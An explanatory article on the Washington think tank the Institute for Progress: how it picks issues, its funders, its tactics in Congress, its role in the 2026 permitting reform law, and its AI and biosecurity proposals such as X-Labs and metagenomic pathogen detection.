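# How the Institute for Progress tries to change US policy, and where AI fits

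## What the Institute for Progress is and how it chooses issues

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a non-partisan think tank in Washington, D.C., that tries to speed up science, technology and industry through specific changes in federal policy. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded it in 2021 and launched it on 20 January 2022. Its staff work in five fields: metascience (the study of how governments fund and organise science, and how they could do it better), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure, and emerging technology, now mostly artificial intelligence.

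Both founders took master's degrees in economics at George Mason University and worked at its Mercatus Center, which is known for free-market research. Their Institute for Progress profiles, *Caleb Watney* and *Alec Stapp*, show that Watney then worked at the centre-right R Street Institute, and Stapp at the Niskanen Center and the International Center for Law and Economics. Both later directed policy work at the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute. Stapp told Tech Refactored, a University of Nebraska podcast, in 2022 that these jobs gave them contacts in both parties. He placed IFP among writers on the left who call themselves supply-side liberals, who want government to help produce more housing, energy and so on, and writers on the right who call themselves state-capacity libertarians, who want free markets plus a government competent enough to do big things. He sympathised with the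 first group "aspirationally" but thought the second was more realistic, because the Biden administration talked about supply and then mostly offered subsidies.

Stapp and Watney ran IFP as co-CEOs until 2026, when Watney left for Coefficient Giving, one of IFP's main funders. Watney remains on IFP's board, and Stapp is now sole CEO. Tim Fist, who previously ran the emerging technology team and was in charge of IFP's AI work, is president, the second post in the organisation. The Institute for Progress' *Tim Fist* profile lists jobs at an AI hardware company and as a machine-learning engineer, then a fellowship at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank.

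### The argument of the launch essay

In *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), Stapp and Watney explain why they started the Institute for Progress. They write that US productivity growth has been in long-term decline since the 1970s, science seems to be slowing, and a subway extension in New York costs up to 15 times as much per kilometre as one in other cities. Yet mRNA vaccines, cheap rocket launches and AI models of molecular biology suggest that large gains are within reach. They blame institutions for the lack of progress. Over fifty years, they argue, the country added veto points (stages at which one actor can block a policy or project) at nearly every level of government, neglected the state's ability to carry things out, and let polarisation raise the stakes of every dispute.

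Stapp later expanded on the first part of that explanation in the Institute for Progress' *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* (2024). He names five sources of vetoes: two chambers of Congress, the Senate filibuster, a separately elected president, a legal system that runs on lawsuits, and federalism. By his count, one party has held the presidency, the House and a filibuster-proof Senate only once since 1981, for seven months in 2009 and 2010. This is a persuasive account of why laws are hard to pass, but it is weaker as an explanation for a slowdown that began in the 1970s, since most of the five are far older. Litigation fits the timing best. Stapp notes that environmental reviews grew from dozens of pages in the 1970s to thousands today, as agencies tried to make them withstand lawsuits.

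The essay's title rests on a second claim, that government can be an obstacle or a catalyst depending on the rules it writes. As an example of an obstacle, Stapp and Watney ask why oil and gas drilling on public land gets easier regulatory treatment than geothermal drilling. They divide the tools government can use as a catalyst into "push" tools, such as research grants, and "pull" tools, which reward results. In an advance market commitment, which is a pull tool, the government promises to buy a large quantity of a product that does not yet exist, so companies can invest without fearing that demand will vanish. Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme for COVID vaccines, used this method.

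The pair had tried the combination before IFP existed. In spring 2020, when officials were debating how to ration masks, they wrote a paper proposing that the federal government both loosen the certification rules for mask makers and guarantee future purchases. Stapp told Tech Refactored that they did not get the exact policy they wanted, but that nobody found an error in the paper.

The founders focus on the United States because, they argue, technology is path-dependent, meaning that early choices about where and how people develop it constrain later ones. They want that development to happen in a big liberal democracy that is friendly to immigrants. Britain, Canada and Australia are too small, and less than 1% of the population in China and India is foreign-born. Germany comes closest, but it has a quarter of the US population and less than a fifth of its economy. The founders also argue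 that even a small chance of improving a trillion-dollar spending bill has enough expected value to justify a good deal of effort, especially on low-profile issues that have not yet become partisan.

### The mission, and two camps on AI

In 2022 IFP said its mission was to "accelerate scientific, technological, and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future". A podcast listing from February 2024, Metacast's *Alec Stapp — Progress is a Policy Choice* (2024), still quoted the phrase about safeguarding humanity's future. By June 2025, Metacast's *How Washington Really Works* (2025) described IFP as working to "accelerate and shape the direction of" progress. IFP uses the same words in its profile on Charity Navigator, a site that rates non-profits. In November 2026 the headline on the Institute for Progress home page was "A think tank for accelerating scientific, technological,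 and industrial progress".

The slogan no longer explicitly mentions safety. This is weak evidence that IFP changed its mind, because "shape the direction" can express much of the same idea and organisations rewrite their slogans for many reasons. But a reader in Washington would now associate the words IFP dropped with one side of an argument about AI.

People in the safety-focused camp give priority to preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and would accept slower development to do so. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put a lot of money into work motivated by concern about long-term risk. Fortune (2023), citing a Politico investigation, reported that the foundation was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

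People in the pro-growth camp prioritise faster development and use of AI, and see regulation as the main danger to it. Some Democrats also favour light regulation. According to Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026), the Searchlight Institute has been urging the party to support looser AI rules and defending the building of data centres.

### Important, neglected, tractable

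IFP borrowed its test for choosing issues from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. IFP's *Team* page lists three questions: whether achieving IFP's goals on the issue would really matter, whether there is a window of opportunity right now, and whether a lot of other people are already working on it.

Effective altruists often treat the answers as factors in a product, roughly:

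good done per extra dollar ≈ importance × tractability × neglectedness

If the factors are multiplied, a very high score on one can make up for a low score on another, but a zero on any of them rules the issue out. IFP publishes no scores or weights, so its version is a guide to judgement. Still, the way it picked its three starting fields looks more like multiplying factors than using a checklist that every issue must pass.

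Metascience matters because the US government is the largest single funder of science in the world, so a small improvement in how it spends the money would have a large effect. Stapp and Watney cite two signs of trouble: lead researchers report spending 44% of their time on grant paperwork, and the average age of a lead researcher at the National Institutes of Health rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. Neglect is the easiest part of the case to make, since hardly anyone had tested which ways of funding science work best. The launch essay offers less on tractability. The best argument for it came from the writer Richard Hanania, who interviewed Stapp just after the launch. Hanania remarked that nobody was going to get heated about metascience on cable news, and Stapp agreed.

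Biosecurity scores highest on importance. Stapp cited an estimate that COVID had cost the American economy $16 trillion, and suggested spending $6 billion a year for ten years to prevent or blunt the next pandemic. Leaving aside discounting, that $60 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of one more such pandemic by 0.4 percentage points. The founders also had a list of things to buy, including wastewater surveillance, genetic sequencing that can spot unknown viruses, and spare capacity for making mRNA vaccines, which shows that the problem is technically tractable. But Congress might not fund the programme, and Stapp conceded that short-term political incentives work against it.

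Immigration is an awkward fit for the test. The case for its importance is strong. By the launch essay's figures, immigrants make up 18% of the US workforce but produce 28% of the country's high-quality patents and have won 38% of its Nobel Prizes in science. But immigration is also one of the most polarised subjects in American politics. When Hanania asked why it was on the list, Stapp answered that "this is one of the less tractable but it's just so important."

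He and Watney then tried to raise the low score by narrowing the issue to high-skilled immigration, which Stapp said more than 70% of Americans support. They favoured executive action, which a president or agency can take under existing law. One target was the O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability". It has no annual cap, but the standard was so vague that applications often ran to about 400 pages. Business lobbies were mostly asking for more H-1B visas, which tie a worker to one employer, so the O-1 was neglected even though immigration as a whole was not. IFP makes the same point on its Team page by contrasting a push for comprehensive immigration reform with clarifying the rules on underused visas. The test seems more useful for choosing a piece of a subject than for ranking whole subjects against each other.

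Stapp told Hanania that a backlash on the right mattered little for executive action, because a Democratic administration was in charge. A weakness in this reasoning is that such tractability lasts only as long as the administration does. By November 2026, two of the three immigration reports on the Institute for Progress home page dealt with proposed federal fees of about $100,000, one on H-1B visas and one on a work programme for foreign graduates in science and engineering.

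IFP also considers whether it has someone able to lead the work, which the three questions leave out, so an issue can pass them and still have to wait. In the same interview, Stapp expected urban policy to be the next field, with climate and energy to follow quickly "if we found the right person to lead that area". IFP instead added infrastructure and emerging technology.

### Policy entrepreneurs

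IFP calls the sort of person it wants a "policy entrepreneur". The term comes from political science. Mintrom, in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (2019), credits John Kingdon, a scholar of Washington politics, with popularising it in 1984, though others had used it earlier. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs could hold office, work for an interest group or work at a research organisation. Their defining trait was that, like business founders, they would risk their own time, effort and reputation, and sometimes their money, for a payoff that might come later. Stapp defines policy entrepreneurs more loosely, as people inside or outside government who work to change policies.

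Most research on policy entrepreneurs concerns individuals, and scholars have asked whether an organisation can qualify. Mintrom thinks the label is reasonable for organisations that consistently train professional staff to promote new policies. IFP at least aims to do this. In an April 2026 episode of ChinaTalk, a podcast on technology and policy, Watney discussed betting on young people as policy entrepreneurs. The episode also included the argument that whoever writes a policy brief should promote it in Congress.

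### Who pays, and on what terms

Open Philanthropy is IFP's biggest backer by published amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* grant page shows $2,215,000 over a year and a half, awarded in October 2021, before the public launch. Open Philanthropy then gave three general support grants totalling $9,341,660 over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, dates that award to March 2023 on its own *Institute for Progress* page and gives an earlier figure of $7.8 million, so the total apparently grew by about $1.5 million.

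Other early money came from the technology world. *Institute for Progress*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists $480,000 as of July 2022 from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. The entry also names FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, the grant programme Emergent Ventures, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. IFP's Team page names more conventional foundations alongside Open Philanthropy: Alfred P. Sloan, Arnold Ventures and Smith Richardson.

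Siviq, a site that compiles tax filings, reports that IFP spent about $3.6 million in what appears to be 2024, three times the 2022 level, and had revenue of $1.1 million. The gap is not necessarily a sign of financial trouble, because non-profits commonly record a multi-year grant as income at the start, and IFP still had net assets of about $3.7 million. Spread evenly, Open Philanthropy's general support would come to $3.1 million a year, about 87% of the spending in that filing. The actual payments may have been less even, but Open Philanthropy probably funded most of the budget for a while.

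Nearly all of IFP's money is unrestricted, and Stapp argues that it should be. He told Hanania that donors usually employ programme managers, who have to show their bosses a product, such as a webinar or a 40-page paper promised twelve months ahead. It is hard to tell whether the paper changed any policy, so producing it becomes the goal. Congress may have moved on to other issues by then, leaving staff to finish a report that no one there needs. With unrestricted money, they can drop the report and help with whatever bill is advancing.

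This is a good argument about incentives, but deliverables, though a poor measure of a think tank's work, are one of the few that an outsider can check. IFP would rather be judged on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Stapp himself calls policy impact "extremely hard to measure". A donor who accepts his terms has to rely on trust and close knowledge of the organisation.

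Critics of donor influence worry about that closeness. The critics in the Fortune report feared that Open Philanthropy's network would draw Washington's attention toward the long-term risks of AI and away from immediate rules that would bind technology firms. Jacobin raised the opposite worry about Searchlight, whose board includes a Democratic donor with a stake in the chip designer Nvidia. Neither complaint mentions IFP by name. The closest IFP comes to a reply is its policy of taking no money from corporations or foreign governments and its preference for unrestricted grants.

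The policy addresses only part of this. A ban on corporate donations would not exclude a rich individual with shares in an AI company or a foundation with strong views of its own. Unrestricted grants keep a funder from dictating a particular report, but the institute still needs the funder to renew them.

Watney's move has brought the two organisations even closer. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Coefficient Giving praised IFP's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" and put Watney in charge of its US AI policy work and its Abundance & Growth Fund, whose director, Matt Clancy, also used to work at IFP. Watney, who sits on IFP's board, therefore oversees grantmaking in the subjects IFP works on. This does not show that the foundation steers IFP's conclusions, and IFP may well influence the foundation instead, since Watney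 spoke of scaling up what he had learned at IFP. But these ties mean the foundation's praise is not an independent assessment. The announcement did not describe any rule for recusing Watney from decisions about IFP.

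## How IFP tries to get a federal policy adopted

After picking an issue, IFP looks for someone in government with the power to make the change and a reason to make it soon. To find that person, it first chooses between executive action and a new law.

Executive action is quicker because it needs no votes in Congress, but it works only where existing law leaves an agency room to decide. Officials had that room with the O-1 visa because they could clarify its vague standard themselves, and in January 2022 the Biden administration announced that it would do so. In *Policy Entrepreneurship*, Renaissance Philanthropy credits a new rule from the immigration agency with a 30% increase in O-1 use and argues that executive action can matter as much as legislation.

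Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors, also tells would-be policy entrepreneurs to find out which document an official must issue and to help write it. A regulation needs a published draft, a round of public comment and a final text. A research programme run by several agencies may need a request for proposals that all of them accept and a memorandum of understanding between them.

However, the next administration can use the same discretion to do the opposite, as with the proposed $100,000 visa fees. Some problems are also outside an agency's control. A long power line needs approval from several states and rights of way from many landowners, which faster federal processing cannot secure.

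### Getting past the veto points

For those problems IFP needs Congress, and the closest thing it has to a manual is Stapp's IFP essay on the American "vetocracy", a term from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Stapp matches the five sources of vetoes with ways around them.

Must-pass bills offer a way around three of the five obstacles: two chambers, the Senate filibuster and a separately elected president. When Stapp wrote, Congress had passed the annual defence bill 61 years in a row and had changed the debt limit 103 times since the Second World War. A small measure attached to such a bill becomes law if the bill does, without needing 60 Senate votes of its own. Budget reconciliation needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its rules exclude anything that isn't mainly about the budget.

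The fourth obstacle is what the legal scholar Robert Kagan calls adversarial legalism, in which private parties settle policy disputes by suing. Stapp cites a study of large energy and transport projects between 2010 and 2018. Of the projects that required a full environmental impact statement, 28% faced lawsuits. He proposes that Congress limit judicial review. It could shorten the deadline for suing, put a time limit on injunctions, let only people who took part in the public comment period sue, or send cases straight to an appeals court.

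Federalism, the fifth, creates a holdout problem, since any state or town along a route can refuse consent until it gets as much as it can in return. Congress can pay states to cooperate or threaten to withhold money. In 1984 it threatened to withhold 10% of highway construction funds from any state with a drinking age below 21, and every state eventually complied. Congress could also move the decision to a federal regulator, as it did for gas pipelines in 1938.

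Some of these remedies are easier to use than others. Attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill gets that one proposal through Congress. Federal control of power lines and limits on lawsuits would remove vetoes permanently, but Congress would have to pass them first.

### Helping the people who write the bill

At the next step, Stapp told Hanania in 2022, committee staff and the offices of party leaders control the text of a big bill. He said the main drafters are often in their mid-thirties with a decade of experience, but the people supporting them are mostly in their twenties, work evenings and weekends, and are badly paid (he recalled a median House salary of about $58,000). The work is also highly technical, because every clause refers to others, so a careless edit can break something elsewhere.

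So IFP offers a legislative subsidy. It asks staff what they are trying to do, finds where their goals overlap with its own, and supplies research, suggested wording and time. Stapp warned against trying to run the process, which makes a think tank "an annoying voice in the room". He also valued knowing former drafters, since they can tell which suggestions are useful.

Helping policymakers makes existing allies more effective but does little to convert opponents, so IFP needs someone with influence over the bill who already shares its goal.

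IFP coordinates with other think tanks to widen support. Stapp thinks staff are more likely to act on "a chorus of voices" than on one small institute. For example, IFP joined the Niskanen Center and other groups in SF YIMBY's *Pro Housing Coalition Statement on the Senate Passage*, which objected that a section of a housing bill would reduce families' options. The Senate had already passed the bill with that section in it, so the groups had either started too late or failed to persuade senators. The tactic is also slightly misleading, because agreement among experts is good evidence for a view only if they reached it separately.

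### How much attention is enough

Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias set out the "Secret Congress" thesis in 2021 in Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring. They noticed that Congress kept passing substantial bipartisan laws while the press described it as gridlocked, and they argue that these bills passed because few people noticed them. In the last two years of the Obama administration, Congress rewrote federal school policy and authorised $305 billion for infrastructure, and in the Trump years it put $35 billion into clean energy research.

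Bazelon and Yglesias argue that when voters associate a bill with the president, passing it helps the president's party, so members of the other party have a reason to oppose it even if they like what it does. If few voters are paying attention, those members can vote for it without giving the president's party a victory. Bazelon and Yglesias cite the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that Congress divides more sharply along party lines on issues the president champions. They advise advocates to avoid partisan labels, educate staff, provide legislative subsidy and skip hashtag campaigns. They also borrow the economist Robin Hanson's image of politics as a tug of war, in which someone who wants to have an effect should pull the rope sideways, where nobody is pulling back.

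The list of quiet successes does not prove that keeping quiet helps, because deep disagreement could both draw attention to an issue and make it hard to negotiate. A reader of Slow Boring made this point about guns and abortion. If so, keeping quiet would not help much. Lee's finding about what happens when a president takes up an issue is better evidence, though presidents may choose issues that already divide the parties.

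Stapp accepts the thesis but thinks some attention helps, a point he and Watney cut from their launch essay. Otherwise, a think tank should not publish anything. When leaders assemble a must-pass bill and the money runs short, they drop whatever nobody is defending. Staff therefore need to have heard of an idea and to believe that a good Democrat or a good Republican could support it, so Stapp thinks arguments among insiders on Twitter matter. But he considers coverage on Rachel Maddow's or Tucker Carlson's television show "the kiss of death" for bipartisan support. He calls the range between obscurity and that kind of coverage a "sweet spot".

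Put roughly as a formula:

chance of adoption = chance of surviving the bargaining × chance of staying non-partisan

More attention raises the first factor and lowers the second, so the product can be highest at a moderate level of attention. Stapp gives no way to identify that level, and an advocate can explain any failure afterwards as too much attention or too little. Opponents also affect how much attention an issue gets, since they can publicize it when that helps them.

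### Permitting reform, 2022 to 2026

Permitting is how government agencies approve projects such as power lines, mines and pipelines. It is the best test of the method, because Stapp wrote down his advice in 2023 and Congress passed a major law three years later.

| Year | Measure | Vehicle | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Senator Joe Manchin's permitting package | Inflation Reduction Act, by reconciliation | Left out, since permitting is not mainly a budget matter |
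| 2022 | The same package | Stopgap spending bill | Failed |
| 2022 | The same package | Defence bill | Failed |
| 2023 | Modest changes to environmental review | Debt-ceiling deal | Became law in June 2023 |
| 2023 | Exemption for subsidised semiconductor plants | Defence bill | Dropped from the final bill; became a separate law in October 2024 |
| 2024 | Energy Permitting Reform Act | Its own bill | Failed |
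| 2025 | SPEED Act | Its own bill | Passed the House, 221–196 |
| 2026 | Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) | Unrelated tax bill | Became law on 3 December 2026 |

Stapp's essay counted both 2023 measures as successes for the piecemeal approach. He was right about the debt-ceiling deal, though he told The Dispatch at the time that it contained only "the lowest-hanging fruit". He counted the semiconductor exemption too early. The Senate had added it to its version of the defence bill, but negotiators removed it, and it became law only when Congress passed the Building Chips in America Act as a separate bill.

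The larger reform then stalled over trust. Two Democratic negotiators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, suspended talks because the Trump administration was blocking offshore wind farms. In *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (February 2026), IFP asked why the party out of power would vote for a deal if the president could cancel its favourite projects afterwards. It proposed a bill called the FREEDOM Act as the way to reach one. A month later, Brugger (2026), in *Housing legislation chips away at permitting reform*, still described the broad talks as largely on hold.

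Whitehouse and Heinrich returned with two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, and introduced BAAJA on 30 September. According to ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a supporter's summary, the bill sets enforceable deadlines for reviews, limits lawsuits and guarantees that permits hold once agencies have granted them. In *The New Rules of Permitting*, Waxman (2026) thought the most important clause was the one that decides "whose decisions last", the problem on which the talks had broken down.

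Other parts of the bill resemble the remedies in Stapp's essay. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reports that more lawsuits would go directly to appeals courts, though lawyers doubted this would always be faster. Stapp (2026), in *It’s now or never for permitting reform in Congress*, stressed that the federal government would get backstop authority to approve transmission lines, which addresses the holdout problem. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) lists deadlines of one year for shorter environmental reviews and two years for full impact statements, which had recently averaged 4.2 years.

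The way BAAJA passed fits the essay less well. Congress had included small changes in must-pass bills but left out the big one. BAAJA's sponsors put their text into a minor tax bill that nobody needed to pass, and it passed because it had the votes, 62–33 in the Senate and 249–176 in the House. This suggests a limit on the must-pass tactic. Party leaders will let a small, uncontroversial item ride on a bill they need, but they have little reason to risk that bill for a large, disputed item.

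Treisman (2026), in *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill*, reported that the Senate passed the bill with little debate, as the Secret Congress thesis predicts. The bill then became a national story. Environmental, tribal and public health groups urged the House to improve or kill it, while the White House pushed for it. Williams (2026), in *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*, reported that Democratic leaders and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed it. The House still passed the bill with 46 Democratic votes, and it would have lost 203–222 if those Democrats had all voted no.

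That fits poorly with the strong version of the thesis. Perhaps the quiet months mattered most, because by the time the public noticed, the sponsors had finished a deal that unions and the clean energy industry supported. But IFP itself went public at the end, when Stapp published his appeal on the widely read blog Noahpinion three days before the House vote. He was aiming at readers close to the undecided Democrats.

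### What a small chance is worth

The founders justify this work by its expected value. The net gain is Δp × V − C, where Δp is the increase in the probability of adoption caused by the work, V is the value of the policy, and C is the cost of the work.

BAAJA is an example. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that finishing impact statements within two years would eventually raise annual output by $82 billion to $164 billion. This example counts only one year of the low figure, as if Congress would otherwise have passed an equally good law a year later. It also uses a hypothetical $5 million for IFP's spending on permitting.

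| Rise in probability due to IFP (Δp) | Expected gain | Net of $5 million cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | $820 million | $815 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $82 million | $77 million |
| 0.006 percentage points | about $5 million | about zero |
| 0 | 0 | −$5 million |

The council works for a president who wanted the bill, and its figure leaves out environmental damage. But even if the true benefit were a tenth as large, IFP would break even by raising the odds by 0.06 percentage points.

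This is less reassuring than it looks, because no one can detect a change that small, so the same calculation would justify almost any campaign on a big enough bill, including a useless one. Δp can also be negative, because on IFP's own theory of attention, a think tank that promotes an idea too loudly makes it less likely to pass. With $82 billion at stake, even a small negative effect would be very expensive.

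### Who gets the credit

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, described IFP as "at the forefront of promoting and explaining" BAAJA. IFP's explainer, *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), came out less than two weeks after the bill did. Smith is a sympathetic source, since he was introducing Stapp's guest post, but it seems safe to say that IFP helped people understand the bill. It is much harder to establish whether IFP changed the bill or the outcome.

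The idea of permit certainty shows why. IFP published its paper on 3 February 2026. The same day, Brugger (2026) reported in *Groups mobilize in favor of bipartisan permitting bill* that many industry groups, unions, think tanks and environmental groups had just backed a different draft with the same aim, the CERTAIN Act. IFP was one of many organisations pressing for something the Democratic negotiators needed anyway. RealClearPolitics' summary of *America Is Finally Getting Permitting Reform* (2026), a City Journal article by Shawn Regan, offers a broader rival explanation, treating the law as a sign of the growing influence of "abundance liberalism", the movement on the left for building more. IFP is part of that movement, so the two explanations overlap, but the movement is far bigger than IFP.

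The Biden administration clarified the O-1 visa rules just as IFP was launching. The outcome matched IFP's agenda almost perfectly, but the new institute can hardly have caused it, whatever its founders had done in earlier jobs. So a later policy's resemblance to an IFP paper is not enough to show that IFP influenced it. Better evidence would be a clause that staff took from an IFP draft, or a negotiator's account of what the text looked like before IFP got involved.

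Even perfect records would not settle how to divide credit among groups that worked for the same policy. Suppose five groups wanted a clause in a bill. If any one of them could have got it in alone, removing one group changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. If the clause needed all five, each can truthfully claim the whole effect, and a donor who adds up those claims could pay for the same law several times over.

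### Is quiet bargaining undemocratic?

Hanania objected to Stapp that the theory seems to be that elites do sensible things as long as the public doesn't notice. Stapp called this "a fair tension to point out" but said public fights are often less democratic than they look, because demagogues in both parties stir people up in bad faith. He also said much of what IFP wants, such as spending to prevent the next pandemic, would be popular if the public were asked.

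The second answer works well for pandemics, where almost everyone gains, but less well for permitting, where tribes and people living near a project may lose a chance to object in court. They are also the most likely to be absent when staff and think tanks work out a text. A Slow Boring reader objected that Social Security, Medicare and civil rights laws all looked impossible until they passed, and that none of them passed in secret. Bazelon and Yglesias partly answer this objection. They accept that loud advocacy can work by winning landslide elections, but their advice is for people who don't have the votes.

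With BAAJA, members voted in public and the press covered the dispute before the House decided. But the House had only twelve days after the Senate vote. Trump signed the law just weeks before control of Congress changed hands (CBS News, *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*, 2026). In *The "Bipartisan" Permitting Reform Bill Is a Surrender to Trump*, Noah (2026) wanted Democrats to wait until January and write a better bill with the majority they had just won. Stapp answers this in his title, and the two failed attempts since 2022 lend his answer some weight. Still, it is hard to argue that voters would have chosen a deal that has to pass before the members they just elected take office.

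### Working across parties or picking one

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another Washington think tank, takes a different approach from IFP. The show notes for an April 2026 ChinaTalk episode with Watney and FAI's Max Bodach describe FAI as building a broad coalition on the right, and IFP as pushing for policies outside the main partisan fights.

A policy group has good reasons to align with one party. Officials tend to trust people who share their politics, and when one administration controls a decision, its trust may be all that matters. A group that works with both parties risks being neither party's first choice for advice. But a partisan group loses much of its access when its party loses power, and it has less to offer when a bill needs votes from the other party, as BAAJA did.

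The two approaches can also complement each other. In 2022 Stapp named Zach Graves of the Lincoln Network, which later became FAI, as a member of IFP's board and praised his work on the centre right. A proposal's supporters are more likely to convince a Republican office if some of them are conservative. From January 2027, with Democrats running Congress and a Republican still in the White House, FAI should have the easier time with agencies and IFP with legislation.

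## How IFP chooses AI projects for government to back

AI was not one of IFP's three starting fields, but by November 2026 three of the five reports featured on its home page were about AI. The founders' 2022 argument already covered AI, because they thought the order in which people develop technologies matters. *Preparing for Launch*, an IFP essay from August 2025, argues that the order matters especially for AI. The same model can help design a virus or detect one, and progress comes fastest in fields with plenty of data, so a small step such as releasing a dataset could change which use arrives first.

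AI also did well on IFP's other tests. The essay puts technical research on misuse and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) at about 2% of AI papers and $100 million a year, so it counted as neglected. There was also a window of opportunity, because the White House had asked the public for ideas that February.

### What markets leave out

IFP expects markets to fail in two ways. First, some benefits of AI will come too slowly because no company can make much money from them. IFP's examples include software that checks published studies by repeating them, treatments that nobody can patent, and basic neuroscience. Second, companies will spend too little on preventing some kinds of harm because most of the damage would fall on other people.

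A made-up example shows how large the second gap can be. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would be worth $100 million to society, but a company that would bear only 5% of the loss would gain only $5 million from it and so wouldn't buy it.

Some people in the safety-focused camp would require a licence for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. IFP agrees with critics who call this approach brittle. It thinks safety researchers have paid too little attention to defences that would still work once dangerous capabilities are cheap and widespread.

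IFP's alternative borrows from two schools of thought. One is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. IFP accepts this idea but considers it incomplete, because it addresses only the risks of new technology and not the problems people already have. IFP cites global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of achievable medical technologies, such as better malaria and tuberculosis vaccines, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. It wants to speed those up as well.

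Defensive accelerationism comes from a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He proposed a broad research programme on defensive technologies that would avoid giving any central authority control. IFP generally shares his preference for building defences over restricting access. In cybersecurity, defenders can quickly fix a flaw with the same AI that found it. In parts of biology, the attacker has the advantage because vaccines and germ-killing lamps take a long time to roll out, so IFP also wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify customers.

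### The Launch Sequence

*Preparing for Launch* is the foreword to IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of proposals by outside experts and IFP staff. The foreword asks what America needs to prepare for advanced AI but nobody will build fast enough by default. IFP usually judges whether a problem is neglected by looking at who is working on it now. This question is harder because it requires predicting who would work on a problem in future if the government did nothing.

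Nine of the 16 original proposals were about science and seven about security. One science proposal would create a database of a million peptides (short chains of amino acids) to help AI find new antibiotics. One security proposal would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source code to remove a common class of security flaw. IFP looked for projects that someone could complete or fully set up by 2030.

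IFP provided a legislative subsidy by sending bound copies to all 535 congressional offices and coordinating proposals to guide the American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make science ten times faster by 2030. Martin Heinrich, who later helped negotiate the permitting law, thanked IFP for coordinating the proposals.

In January 2026 IFP opened a continuing call for proposals and added a third subject, adapting institutions to AI. Applicants send a pitch of 200 to 400 words explaining why the market will not solve the problem in time. IFP helps the chosen authors write a plan of under 2,000 words, which it expects to take 8 to 14 weeks, and then introduces them to funders and possible co-founders. Authors get $10,000 on publication. IFP also pays $1,000 for a successful referral or for a new idea that someone else writes up. It claims no ownership of the results.

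The first collection was aimed mainly at the federal government, but IFP now also wants projects that can go ahead with philanthropic money alone, without going through Congress. This approach also brings IFP closer to the AI industry, despite its ban on corporate donations. The call cites the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment to AI resilience and curing diseases as a reason to have plans ready, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba is one of the advisers who help vet them.

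IFP's best claim to have influenced policy is X-Labs. In August 2025 Watney proposed creating 25 independent research organisations under that name, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) then planned a similar programme called Tech Labs, and in May 2026 it announced the $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative, which appears to be the same plan renamed. The shared name is stronger evidence of IFP's influence than a similar idea alone would be, and NSF acknowledges that think tanks, metascience experts and study commissions informed the design. But Watney told the American Institute of Physics that the idea of flexible block grants had been "bubbling up in the ecosystem for a little bit".

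It is too early to say whether X-Labs will work. NSF had still not written the criteria for the first phase less than a month before one set of proposals was due, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*.

### One proposal in detail: finding new diseases

The standard laboratory test for a virus uses probes that attach only to the genome of a pathogen chosen in advance, so it often misses a new one. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm wants to solve this problem, which he thinks is becoming more urgent because AI may help more people engineer viruses. Leading models beat the vast majority of experts on a test of 322 advanced questions written by 57 virologists.

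Metagenomic sequencing breaks up all the DNA and RNA in a sample, reads the fragments and compares them with known genomes. Fragments that match nothing may come from a new pathogen. Grimm imagines one AI model picking a few hundred unusual sequences out of billions and another predicting the shape of the protein each one encodes. A sequence might match no known virus and still encode a protein very like the one influenza uses to infect cells. An AI agent would then dismiss the harmless sequences and send the rest to a person.

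Grimm wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to build the system within two to three years, at a cost of up to $100 million a year. He assigns $80 million of that to collecting and sequencing samples:

| Samples | Cost | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 US airports | $44 million | Detect a new respiratory pathogen before it infects 0.015% of air travellers (about 1 in 6,700) |
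| Aircraft wastewater at six airports | $10 million | Detect a different set of pathogens before they infect 0.04% of travellers (1 in 2,500) |
| Patients' respiratory samples that test negative for known pathogens | $26 million | Detect diseases that make people ill quickly |

The thresholds come from simulations. The health department would write rules for sharing the data, including how to remove human DNA. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, would fund software to analyse the data. Grimm compares the plan to weather radar, which the government built and whose data it made public so that private companies could develop better forecasts.

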